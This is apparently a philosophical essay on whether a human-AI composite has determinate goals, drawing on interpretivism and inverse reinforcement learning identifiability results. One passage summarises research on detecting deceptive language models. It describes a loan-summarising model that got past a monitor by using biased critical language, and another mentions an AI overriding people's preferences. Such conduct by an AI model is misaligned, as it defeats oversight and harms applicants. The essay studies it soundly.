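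Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, came to think that it was a mistake to interpret Karl in isolation, and this view could help H. A state of a mass-produced calculator counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. The state still counts as having that number in the register even in a defective calculator where it does something else. In the same way, Karl may want fame because he is in a state that amounts to wanting fame in most people, even if it works oddly in him.

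Suppose the interface in the two-option case is one of a thousand of the same model, and in nearly all the others the output follows the person in 95% of conflicts. An interpreter could say that this composite also wants what its user wants but is defective. But it also belongs to the class of all human-AI pairs, in which the AI may usually prevail, and it may be unusual enough to deserve a class of its own. Karl is plainly a human being, but nobody has settled what kind of thing a coupled system is. Lewis recognised that it can be unclear which kind is relevant, and he counted it as a further source of indeterminacy if different choices lead to conflicting desires.

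J. R. G. Williams gives reasons an even larger role in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), a defence of interpretivism. He holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes best sense of how a subject is disposed to act in light of its experiences. The beliefs and desires it assigns should be consistent, and they should also be ones the subject has good reason to hold. This excludes many perverse interpretations, such as the one on which a person is glad that strangers suffer. However, Williams thinks that something other than interpretation, involving biological function, first has to settle what the subject experiences and which actions it intends. That is difficult for a composite, because the person sees the room while the assistant receives text, and each output may be something that only one of them was trying to produce.

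Elliott argues that Lewis's own theory has no such preliminary stage. On this reading, experiences, beliefs, desires and intentions all get their content together, from their causal relations to one another and to the world. The interpreter then doesn't need to list the composite's experiences in advance, but divided evidence is still a difficulty, because the interpreter has to find one network of states in which information from both components leads to action in a sensible way.

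### Rationalisation and simplicity

Under Lewis's rationalisation principle, the interpreter ascribes beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. Given those beliefs and desires, no other option open to him should have higher expected utility than the one he takes.

Because Lewis allows ties, J passes every time, even in conflicts, where its agent is indifferent. Without the added false beliefs, H and A each rationalise 95 outputs. T is harder to score because each of its agents rationally names its own favourite every time, but in a conflict the coin selects the output rather than any agent.

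J's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that was indifferent to everything would act rationally whatever it did. In the conflict cases J could not have failed, whereas H could have and did half the time. Those failures do not disqualify H, since, as Elliott stresses, Lewis expected people to be only roughly rational. They do put H behind J on this standard, but how far behind depends on how much credit an interpretation deserves for being right when it could not have been wrong.

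Lewis's 1974 principles mention simplicity only for the grammar of Karl's language, but an interpreter could also prefer simpler accounts of goals. H has the fewest agents and goals, with one of each, while J has one agent and two goals, and T has two agents and a coin. But H must also include an account of the errors, and it is unclear whether "one goal, plus random mistakes in half of all conflicts" is simpler than "two goals of equal weight".

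A deeper problem is that simplicity depends on vocabulary. Lewis showed this for theories of nature. For any theory, however complicated, we can invent a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. The whole theory then shrinks to "everything is F". We can do the same with goals. If "zav" means whichever option the interface outputs, we can interpret the composite as always wanting the zav option. This interpretation has one agent, one goal and no errors, and it is as worthless as Dennett's account of the lectern. A related formal result about inferring goals from behaviour shows that a preference for simplicity alone does not lead to the reasonable interpretation.

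### Natural and gerrymandered goals

Lewis's remedy was to rank properties by how natural they are. He thought that natural properties mark real similarities between things, while others group things arbitrarily, and he assumed that this difference is objective. Other things being equal, an interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires about the more natural properties. For example, if someone seems to want a long life, the interpreter should ascribe that desire, rather than a desire for a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were born on a Monday and for a long life otherwise.

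Lewis's main example comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A student who does sums with small numbers might intend to add, or he might intend to "quadd", which gives the same results as adding until a number exceeds some bound and then always gives 5. If he has never met a number that large, his answers fit both. Lewis held that the student intends to add, and that nothing further about him has to make this so. In his words, "addition can win by default" if nothing the student does or thinks shows that he intends to quadd. Quadding means doing different things in different cases, so a student who intended it would have to do or think something to show it, such as resolving to tease philosophers.

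The principle can help us choose between interpretations of a coupled system. Suppose that every conflict so far took place in the morning and the output always followed the person. The composite may want what the person wants, or it may want what she wants until noon and what the assistant's objective favours afterwards. Both interpretations fit the record equally well, but the second is a patchwork, so we should prefer the first, H, by default. If the output then started to follow the assistant's objective in afternoon conflicts, that would be the positive evidence required to support the patchwork. The principle also rules out the zav option.

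It does much less to separate the original four interpretations, because "what the person wants" and "quick acceptance" are both fairly ordinary properties. If the assistant's real objective were some tangled function left over from its training, that would count against A, but it would also count against J and T, since both include that objective. J's combined goal is not a patchwork either, since it consists of two ordinary desires.

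Lewis also thought that some things are better marked off than others. His example is a cat called Bruce, who has a sharp boundary where density and chemistry suddenly change, unlike the cat-shaped portion of miscellaneous matter a few steps behind him. A person is better marked off than a person plus an implant plus a remote program. Using this to favour T's two agents over J's one would take a further argument that only well-marked things can have thoughts, because Lewis was explaining which things words and thoughts are about.

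Philosophers disagree about how much weight naturalness deserves. Elliott regards it as one factor among several, and not an especially essential one. If people merely find some properties more natural than others, the ranking reflects their habits and not a fact about the system they are interpreting. Lewis's reply depends on some properties being objectively more natural than others. If they are, favouring natural properties is part of what makes something the content of a thought, not a guess about what people tend to think.

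### Whether Lewis expected ties

Lewis refused to accept a tie between radically different interpretations only when they met all the requirements perfectly. He found it hard to deny that ties could arise through compromise, when no interpretation meets every requirement and different ways of balancing them give different answers. He suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example.

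The composite is much like the thief. H ascribes the most intelligible goal but requires adding slips or unexcused mistakes. J fits the outputs but includes an odd desire, and it works less well when the components have different information. T accommodates that difference but does not treat the composite as one agent with a goal. An interpreter will choose H if they care most about intelligible desires, or T if they care most about divided evidence. A critic of premise 2 who relies on Lewis would have to show that one way of weighing these considerations is correct, and Lewis did not offer weights.

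Elliott's reading would at least put the criteria in order. Fit with the causal roles of beliefs and desires comes first, and limits on what it is reasonable to believe or want serve mainly to choose among interpretations that fit equally well. Without the added false beliefs, H then loses to J on fit, and its more human goal is never considered. Elliott contrasts this with Anandi Hattiangadi's reading, which treats interpretation as a vote between charity, rationalisation and naturalness. On that reading, H's appealing goal could outweigh its five misses. Elliott objects that considering Karl's actual evidence and his actual behaviour separately leaves out what he would have done on different evidence. If he is right, H depends on its repaired version, which includes the unexcused mistakes.

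Lewis said in the postscripts that if several interpretive schemes beat the rest but tie with each other, or can't be compared, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those schemes conflict. One may credit Karl only with the attitudes that all the schemes assign, as in Byrne's repair of premise 1, or, more daringly, with any attitude that at least one of them assigns. If H and A tied, the more daring policy would give the composite both goals. This resembles J but leaves out J's claim that the two goals count equally.

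Elliott doubts that Lewis was an interpretivist in the usual sense, because he thought of beliefs and desires as real inner states that cause behaviour. A Lewisian might therefore reject premise 1 as it stands, but that would not by itself make goals determinate. On Lewis's view, an inner state's usual role and the constraints on content make it a desire for one thing rather than another, and two interpretations can still fit these equally well. The constraints come from the everyday understanding of minds, and Elliott adds that Lewis expected this understanding to give few definite answers about rare and unusual cases. It developed for dealing with other people, so it could settle what Karl wants without settling what a composite wants.

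### When the AI's own goals are uncertain

In the two-option case, the assistant has a known objective. Many actual assistants run on language models, and it is less clear that these models have goals at all. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the question into whether such models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

They think the evidence for representation is strong. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second, simpler program to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The second program was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

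However, a model that represents the board does not necessarily want to win. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial issue is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They also mention, but do not pursue, the possibility that language models differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how existing concepts apply to them.

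Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, encounter a practical version of the trade-off between beliefs and goals. The Google DeepMind researchers examine methods for detecting strategic deception, in which a model tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Testing a detector requires examples already labelled as deceptive or honest. But the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals, and they argue that for current language models these may be underdetermined even in principle.

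Suppose a model calls a product dangerous in one conversation, but in another calls it safe after a prompt about the company that makes it. The model may still believe the product is dangerous and want to mislead the user. Or the prompt may have changed its belief, so that its new answer is sincere. Smith and colleagues found that prompts sometimes appear to change what a model believes. They also discuss prompts that put a model in a fictional scenario, where it may only be playing a deceptive character.

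Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to get past the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues compare a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Seeing what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical would help to decide between these interpretations. Researchers can similarly vary a model's prompt, but they have to track how each change affects the model's beliefs.

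Davidson's interpreter could hold fixed the speaker's belief that it was raining because the speaker was standing in the rain. A prompt is a much less reliable guide to what a model believes, since the same text can give the model evidence, instructions and a role to play. In a composite with such an assistant, an interpreter may know fairly well what the person believes and wants and still be unable to say what A, J and T ascribe to the assistant's side.

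## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

Davidson, Lewis and Williams needed standards such as charity because behaviour alone fits too many interpretations. Researchers who use computers to infer goals from behaviour face the same problem. They have proved which goals fit a given policy and which of them further observation can rule out. Philosophers had met a simpler version of the problem earlier, when engineers first built machines that seemed to pursue targets.

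### One missile, several targets

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make purpose respectable by studying how an object's output, meaning any change it makes in its surroundings, relates to its input. They left out the object's internal structure. Garson explains in *Function and Teleology* that, on the theories that grew from this work, a system has a goal if its parts compensate for disturbances so that it reaches or stays in some state. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in this sense, since it corrects its course when the target moves.

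In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that the same behaviour fits several goals. Every turn that brings a missile closer to an aircraft also brings it closer to the engine and the pilot, so the missile's path doesn't show which of the three is its goal.

Some candidate goals are easy to exclude. If the aircraft drops a flare and the missile follows the flare, its goal was not to hit the pilot. But its goal may be to hit the source of heat, or only to get a reading that puts the heat in the centre of its sensor. Tampering with the sensor would not show which. The missile would turn to centre the false reading if it wanted only a centred reading, but also if it wanted to hit the heat source and had a false belief about where it was.

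Wimsatt (1970) says in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that objections like Scheffler's were aimed mainly at the assumption that the system can be treated as a black box. Garson also cites Scheffler for the related problem that a system can have a goal and never reach it, so defining goals by success is too strict. But once an observer allows for failure, even more goals fit the behaviour, because anything the system does against a proposed goal may be a failure to achieve it. Defenders of H (one agent that wants what the person wants) rely on this when they count five of the composite's outputs as slips.

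In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) repeat Scheffler's point that a mouse running through a maze to some cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. An experimenter can swap the cheese or feed the mouse beforehand, but each result leaves a finer question open, such as whether the mouse wants to eat the cheese now or secure it for later. In general, adding a condition to a description of a goal gives a second description, and the behaviour so far may fit both. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure objectively how goal-directed a system is. Their examples show only that no finite set of tests excludes every refinement of a goal. The same is true of most hypotheses, and few of these refinements would matter to someone who wants to know whether a coupled human-AI system serves its user.

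### Any behaviour maximises something

The compensation definition also covers too much. Garson points out that a pendulum and a ball in a bowl both settle at their lowest point from many different starting positions. Both would count as pursuing a goal unless the definition also required a particular mechanism, such as negative feedback.

Utility functions have the same weakness in a purer form. Take any policy $\pi$ and define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does in each situation $s$ and 0 to every other action $a$:

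$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(s) = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns the highest possible reward in every situation, so it is optimal for $R_\pi$. This is the "zav" goal again, under which the composite always wants whatever it outputs. A reward that is the same for every action also fits the policy, since no other action ever scores higher.

Learning that a system maximises some utility function therefore tells us nothing new about it, but learning that it maximises a particular one may, if someone could have written that function down before seeing what the system did.

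One could also limit what utility may depend on. Suppose a woman pays a small fee every morning to have tea instead of coffee, and a small fee every afternoon to have coffee instead of tea. If her utility depends only on drinks and money, no utility function explains both payments. The natural response is that she cares about the time of day, and a utility function that includes time fits her easily. So how much the claim rules out depends on which differences between situations we let an agent care about. Lewis's preference for natural properties is one way to set that limit.

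### Inferring a reward from a policy

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward function. This is useful when people can show what they want more easily than they can describe it, as with driving.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent is optimal. An observer knows the environment, meaning the possible states, the available actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The observer also knows what the agent does in every state. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the agent's policy, with later rewards discounted. A reward function $R$ fits the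 policy if, for every state and every alternative action,

$$Q_R(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s,a).$$

Usually infinitely many reward functions satisfy all these inequalities. Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds.

Representational ambiguity concerns how we write the reward down. If we multiply every reward by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, the agent's choices stay the same in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also count a constant reward, which is the same in every state, as representational ambiguity. No experiment can exclude it, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may happen to behave exactly like one that isn't. This seems more serious than a change of units, because an agent with a constant reward has no goals at all.

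Experimental ambiguity arises because one environment doesn't test everything the agent cares about. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest route to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y when that doesn't lengthen its route. An experimenter can move the walls to find out. In one layout, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y. If it stays there, and it discounts rewards by 20% for each step of delay, then y must be worth at least $0.8^7$, or about a fifth, of what x is worth.

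Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can arrange any environment can remove this kind of ambiguity to any desired precision. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst states. For each other state, the agent then chooses between having it for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble gives the best state 30% of the time, the certain state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best). The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because many of these choices fit into one environment.

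Using more than one environment can make reward estimates much more accurate. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, with rewards between 0 and 10, even the best method that used only one maze was off by more than 5, on average, on the square it misjudged most.

This resolves many of Scheffler's cases, but only if the agent is optimal. A suboptimal agent might choose y because it forgot where x was. Using the same method on the composite also requires assuming that there is one agent whose reward we are looking for, which defenders of T (two agents and a coin toss) deny.

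### Separating the reward from the planner

People forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge risks, so their behaviour depends on more than what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call everything else that produces the behaviour a planner. In their notation, a planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. It includes all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. The observer tries to decompose the policy $\pi$, that is, to find the planner and the reward with

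$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. So any remaining ambiguity can't come from a lack of observations.

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives, so it returns $\pi$ when it receives $R$.

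So every goal fits every policy. This holds even if we exclude planners that ignore their reward, because we can define a planner that returns $\pi$ for $R$ and an optimal policy for every other reward function. Such a planner is flawed because it treats one goal differently from all the others for no reason, but the theorem doesn't exclude planners with this flaw.

Armstrong and Mindermann then look at three pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy but explain nothing. Suppose a man's policy is to drink tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon.

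| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| $p_\pi$, which returns $\pi$ for any reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and acts automatically |
| $p_g$, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward | $R_\pi$, which gives 1 to what he does and 0 to the rest | He wants exactly what he does and never makes a mistake |
| $-p_g$, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | $-R_\pi$, which gives −1 to what he does and 0 to the rest | He wants to avoid exactly what he does and always fails |

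The first pair fits because $p_\pi$ always returns $\pi$. The second fits because tea scores 1 and coffee 0 in the morning, so $p_g$ selects tea, and the scores are reversed in the afternoon. The third fits because tea scores −1 and coffee 0 in the morning, and $-p_g$ selects the lower-scoring drink, which is again tea.

The last pair is a special case of a general trick. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, so that it does for each reward what $p$ would do for the opposite one. If $p(R) = \pi$, then

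$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If we can explain someone's behaviour by a sensible goal and some ordinary failings, we can explain it equally well by the opposite goal and different failings. For example, a woman who mostly eats vegetables but sometimes eats cake may want to be healthy and have a weak will. Or she may want to ruin her health and be very bad at pursuing that goal.

Two opposite goals can both be plausible explanations of the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his manner that he has the one hand that beats hers, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In this game the two reward functions are exact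 opposites. We could learn more by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who judge each other this way already assume a lot about how others think.

A post about the result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares such pairs with rival theories in physics. Suppose someone proposes that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour either theory over the other, and either will do for prediction. The choice between goals can matter a great deal, because someone may want to act on them. One commenter imagines an AI that predicts everything people do but gives them heroin, because it supposes that they want it and avoid it by mistake.

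### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot rule out the degenerate pairs by calling them contrived and preferring simpler explanations, although that response often works against other results of the "anything fits" kind.

They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it, written $K$. Take any pair $(p,R)$ that fits the policy. Given a program for the pair, we can produce the policy by adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". If this instruction has length $c_1$, then

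$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1.$$

So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. In the other direction, we can turn the policy into the pair $(p_\pi, 0)$ with another short instruction, "return this policy whatever the reward, and set the reward to zero". If that has length $c_2$, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2.$$

Suppose the policy takes 10,000 symbols and each instruction takes 50. Then every pair that fits needs at least 9,950 symbols, and the degenerate one needs at most 10,050. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs, so simplicity can't count heavily against any of them.

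A simplicity rule can't count heavily against the reversed goal either, because $(-p,-R)$ is the original pair with two minus signs added. A strict rule could still select whichever pair is a few symbols shorter, but which one is shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a built-in command for finding the highest number or the lowest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they do not prove, that the pair most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their main reason is that a reasonable pair has to specify how biased the person is in every situation. For example, researchers found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair must include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone does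 not determine which part of a price is bias. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people's judgements of their own values shift with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a reasonable pair contains information about the interpreter. If so, the best interpretation may not reflect only facts about the system.

They add that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple way of inferring goals from behaviour. That is weaker evidence, because very few of those thinkers were looking for an algorithm. But the case against simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity would give us no reason to choose it over them.

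Armstrong and Mindermann themselves add the important caveat that a program's length depends on the language. One could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Their results hold only for languages in which operations such as applying a planner or changing a sign are short. Most programming languages are like this, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Lewis met the same difficulty with his predicate F. Someone who accepts his ranking of properties by naturalness could favour a language with short words for ordinary human desires. A desire for health would then have a short description, but the description of the reversed goal would be almost as short unless the language also had a long word for "not".

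Other measures of complexity do no better. If we count running time as well as length, the automatic pair $(p_\pi, 0)$ is still only about as complex as the policy itself. If we limit only the reward's complexity, that pair still qualifies because its reward is zero. If we require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, we can meet the requirement by using one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

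### The composite as a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about humans, but their method also applies to the two-option case. Their planners return deterministic policies, whereas the interface picks at random when there is a conflict. The theorem's proof still holds if we let planners return probabilities.

Each pair in the table uses the earlier utility functions, $u_H$ for the person and $u_A$ for the assistant, and produces exactly the interface's policy.

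| Reward | Planner | Outputs out of 100 that no alternative would beat |
|---|---|---|
| $u_H$ | Takes the better option, but tosses a coin if the assistant recommends the other | 95 |
| $u_A$ | Takes the better option, but tosses a coin if the person signals for the other | 95 |
| $u_H + u_A$ | Takes the better option, and tosses a coin if they are equally good | 100 |
| $-u_H$ | The negative of the planner for $u_H$ | 5 |

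In the decomposition with $u_H$, the composite wants what the person wants, and the AI is a part of the planner that interferes much as an advertisement might. In the decomposition with $u_A$, the composite wants what the assistant's objective favours, and the person is a source of bias. These two decompositions are H and A with the slips built in, and the pair with $u_H + u_A$ is J, one agent with both goals. T does not appear because a planner-reward pair describes a single agent.

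H and A are about equally simple. If we take the signal and the recommendation as given, swapping the words "person" and "assistant" turns each description into the other. If we also describe where those two inputs come from, the two descriptions are still about the same length overall. A's reward is much simpler, because a target such as quick acceptance takes a line to write down, while a person's wishes about meals, messages and visitors could fill a book. But the outputs depend on those wishes under either interpretation, so A's planner has to include them.

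Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar case in an appendix on AI systems that override what people want, for instance through propaganda, drugs or forced brain surgery. They imagine a person who acts in her usual way until an AI changes her, and who then perfectly pursues some other goal. Two interpretations fit everything she does. On the first, she is still rational, and her goal was always to act one way before the change and another way after it. On the second, her goal stayed the same and the AI took control of her planner.

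They propose to detect overriding by regret, the difference between the reward an agent could have had and the reward it gets. An AI overrides a person if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret. But the amount of regret depends on which reward we ascribe. In the two-option case, $u_H$ gives a total regret of 5, all from the conflicts in which the output followed the assistant. $u_A$ also gives 5, all from the other conflicts, and $u_H + u_A$ gives zero. So we can't use regret to find out whether the assistant overrode the composite's goal, because we would need to know the goal first.

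The theorem only partly supports premise 2 of the central argument, that some interpretations tie as best. It proves that many interpretations fit the policy, but not that any of them are equally good. Like Lewis's swapped worlds, it also shows nothing specific to coupled systems. We don't yet know whether the assumptions that rule out silly decompositions of a person would also favour one of H, A and J over the others.

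### Limiting the planner

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids the theorem by allowing only one kind of planner. A common choice is noisy rationality, on which an agent usually takes the better option and makes more mistakes when less is at stake. For two options $x$ and $y$,

$$\ln \frac{P(x)}{P(y)} = k\,[u(x) - u(y)],$$

where $k$ is a positive number that measures how reliable the agent is. This excludes the reversed goal, because a noisily rational agent can't prefer the worse option.

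This model also gives a definite answer about the composite. It never gives an option a probability of exactly 1, so suppose a small fault makes the interface output the agreed option only 99% of the time. When the two inputs agree, the odds are 99 to 1, so $k$ times the difference in utility between the options is the logarithm of 99, about 4.6. When they conflict, each option has a probability of 1/2, so the logarithm of the odds is 0 and the two options must be equally good. H doesn't fit, because $u_H$ puts the person's option one point ahead in both situations, and A fails for the same reason. J fits with $k$ at about 2.3, because its options differ by two points when the inputs agree and by none when they conflict.

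This result is only weak support for J, though, because the model assumes that a noisily rational agent's errors depend only on how much is at stake. That excludes the possibility that the assistant regularly diverts the composite from its goal, which is what H's defender thinks is happening. Armstrong and Mindermann report that noisy rationality fits human behaviour better than perfect rationality does, but that it leads to wrong conclusions when people repeat their mistakes. If a man buys a doughnut every time he passes the bakery and regrets it every time, someone using the model would infer that he is happy with his doughnuts.

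Even with the right planner, some ambiguity may remain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several common sources of data, including expert demonstrations, only partly determine the reward, however much data there is. One reason is that moving rewards earlier or later can leave behaviour unchanged. For example, an agent could receive a bonus whenever it enters a certain room and lose it on leaving, with the deduction made large enough to cancel the effect of discounting. No route gains or loses overall, so the agent behaves as before, although its rewards are different.

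*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the data source as a function $f$ that turns the true reward $R^*$ into what the observer sees. The observer could infer any reward $R$ for which $f(R) = f(R^*)$. The data can't distinguish between these rewards, but often this doesn't matter, because they all lead to the same outcome in the intended use. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends this approach to agents that don't discount future rewards exponentially, such as someone who plans to save next month but spends the money when the month arrives.

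More varied data can shrink the group of goals that fit an agent's behaviour. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random, which makes them behave much like noisily rational agents. An observer can recover such an agent's reward up to a constant after seeing it act on that reward with two different discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments.

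Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's result, these results assume the planner is known. They establish what then remains open about the goal, which is sometimes only a matter of notation, but they don't show how to find the planner. Choosing the wrong planner can mislead an observer, so Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out which errors in the assumed planner each standard method can tolerate. That helps if the assumed planner is nearly right, but with the composite, people disagree about whether the AI belongs to the planner at all.

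### Assumptions about rationality

People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake. They compare their result with David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

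Quite weak assumptions exclude most of the silly decompositions. If a system wants something, its reward isn't zero everywhere. If it sometimes makes mistakes, its reward isn't just a copy of its policy. If it gets what it wants more often than it would by chance, it doesn't have the reversed goal. In the two-option case, choosing at random would produce the person's option about 50 times in 100, but the composite produces it 95 times, so it can hardly be trying to thwart her.

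But the composite also gives the assistant's option 95 times, so this assumption doesn't distinguish H from A. Assuming that the composite sometimes makes mistakes might count against J, under which none of its choices are mistakes, but only if we already think it chose wrongly in some of the conflicts. To choose H, we need to assume that the assistant's influence biases the composite's choices and the person's influence does not.

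Most people would make that assumption about propaganda or forced brain surgery. It is harder to defend for an assistant that the person chose and could switch off. If she installed it to save time, then quick acceptance is partly her own aim, and an output that follows the assistant in a conflict may not be a mistake. If the manufacturer chose that objective to keep her using the product, the same output looks much more like interference, even though the composite's policy could be identical in both cases.

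## Measures of goal-directedness and what they leave open

Dennett proposed that a system has goals if observers can predict it well by supposing that it does. He gave no way to measure this, but several research groups have since developed mathematical measures based on his proposal. We can use their measures to compare the interpretations H (one agent that wants what the person wants), A (one agent that wants what the assistant's objective favours), J (one agent with both goals) and T (two agents and a coin toss).

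### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two ways of predicting an object that moves around a small grid with four coloured balloons on it. If the object is a device, a fixed rule determines its next move from what is in front of it and which way it last went. If it is an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes the best route there, with some random errors. The observer starts by giving each possibility a probability of 1/2. The observer then works out how probable the object's moves would be under each, averaging over all the rules for a device and all the balloons for an agent, and applies Bayes' rule.

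When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were more than 900 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, its moves were far more probable under the device description. An object that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent because simple rules predicted its path even worse than the agent description did.

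In another trial, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It counted as an agent if the observer allowed for agents that change their goals, and as a device otherwise. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions. They treat a thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

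The method works only because the observer limits the possible goals in advance, here to four balloons. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) remove this limit. They let an observer attribute any goal and any beliefs about the environment, and prove that every system then acts optimally on some interpretation. For example, an observer can always interpret a deterministic system as believing that any other behaviour would make success impossible. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) therefore questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from other systems by their behaviour, even in principle. McGregor and colleagues add that their framework cannot yet show which of the possible attributions are better.

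### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score particular goals instead of sorting systems into agents and devices. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese to its left or its right and goes one way or the other. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and a utility function $U$ gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To score this goal, we need to know what a mouse with the goal would do, which depends on how competent that mouse is.

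MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little as possible about the mouse beyond its success. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For a single decision $d$ in a situation $s$, these policies all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}.$$

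This is the noisily rational agent of inverse reinforcement learning, where $\beta$ measures the agent's reliability. If $\beta$ is zero, the agent chooses at random. As $\beta$ grows, the agent becomes more likely to choose the best option, and if $\beta$ is negative, it favours worse options.

The score of a policy $\pi$ for the goal $U$, when there are $n$ options, is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

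We choose the $\beta$ that best predicts what the system does, take the average logarithm of the probability it gives to that behavior, and subtract the same average for random guessing. If the system makes several decisions, we add up the terms for each one.

The best prediction is that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires a $\beta$ of $\ln 2$. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2$, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives $\ln \frac{1}{2}$, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options, and one that went left or right at random would score zero.

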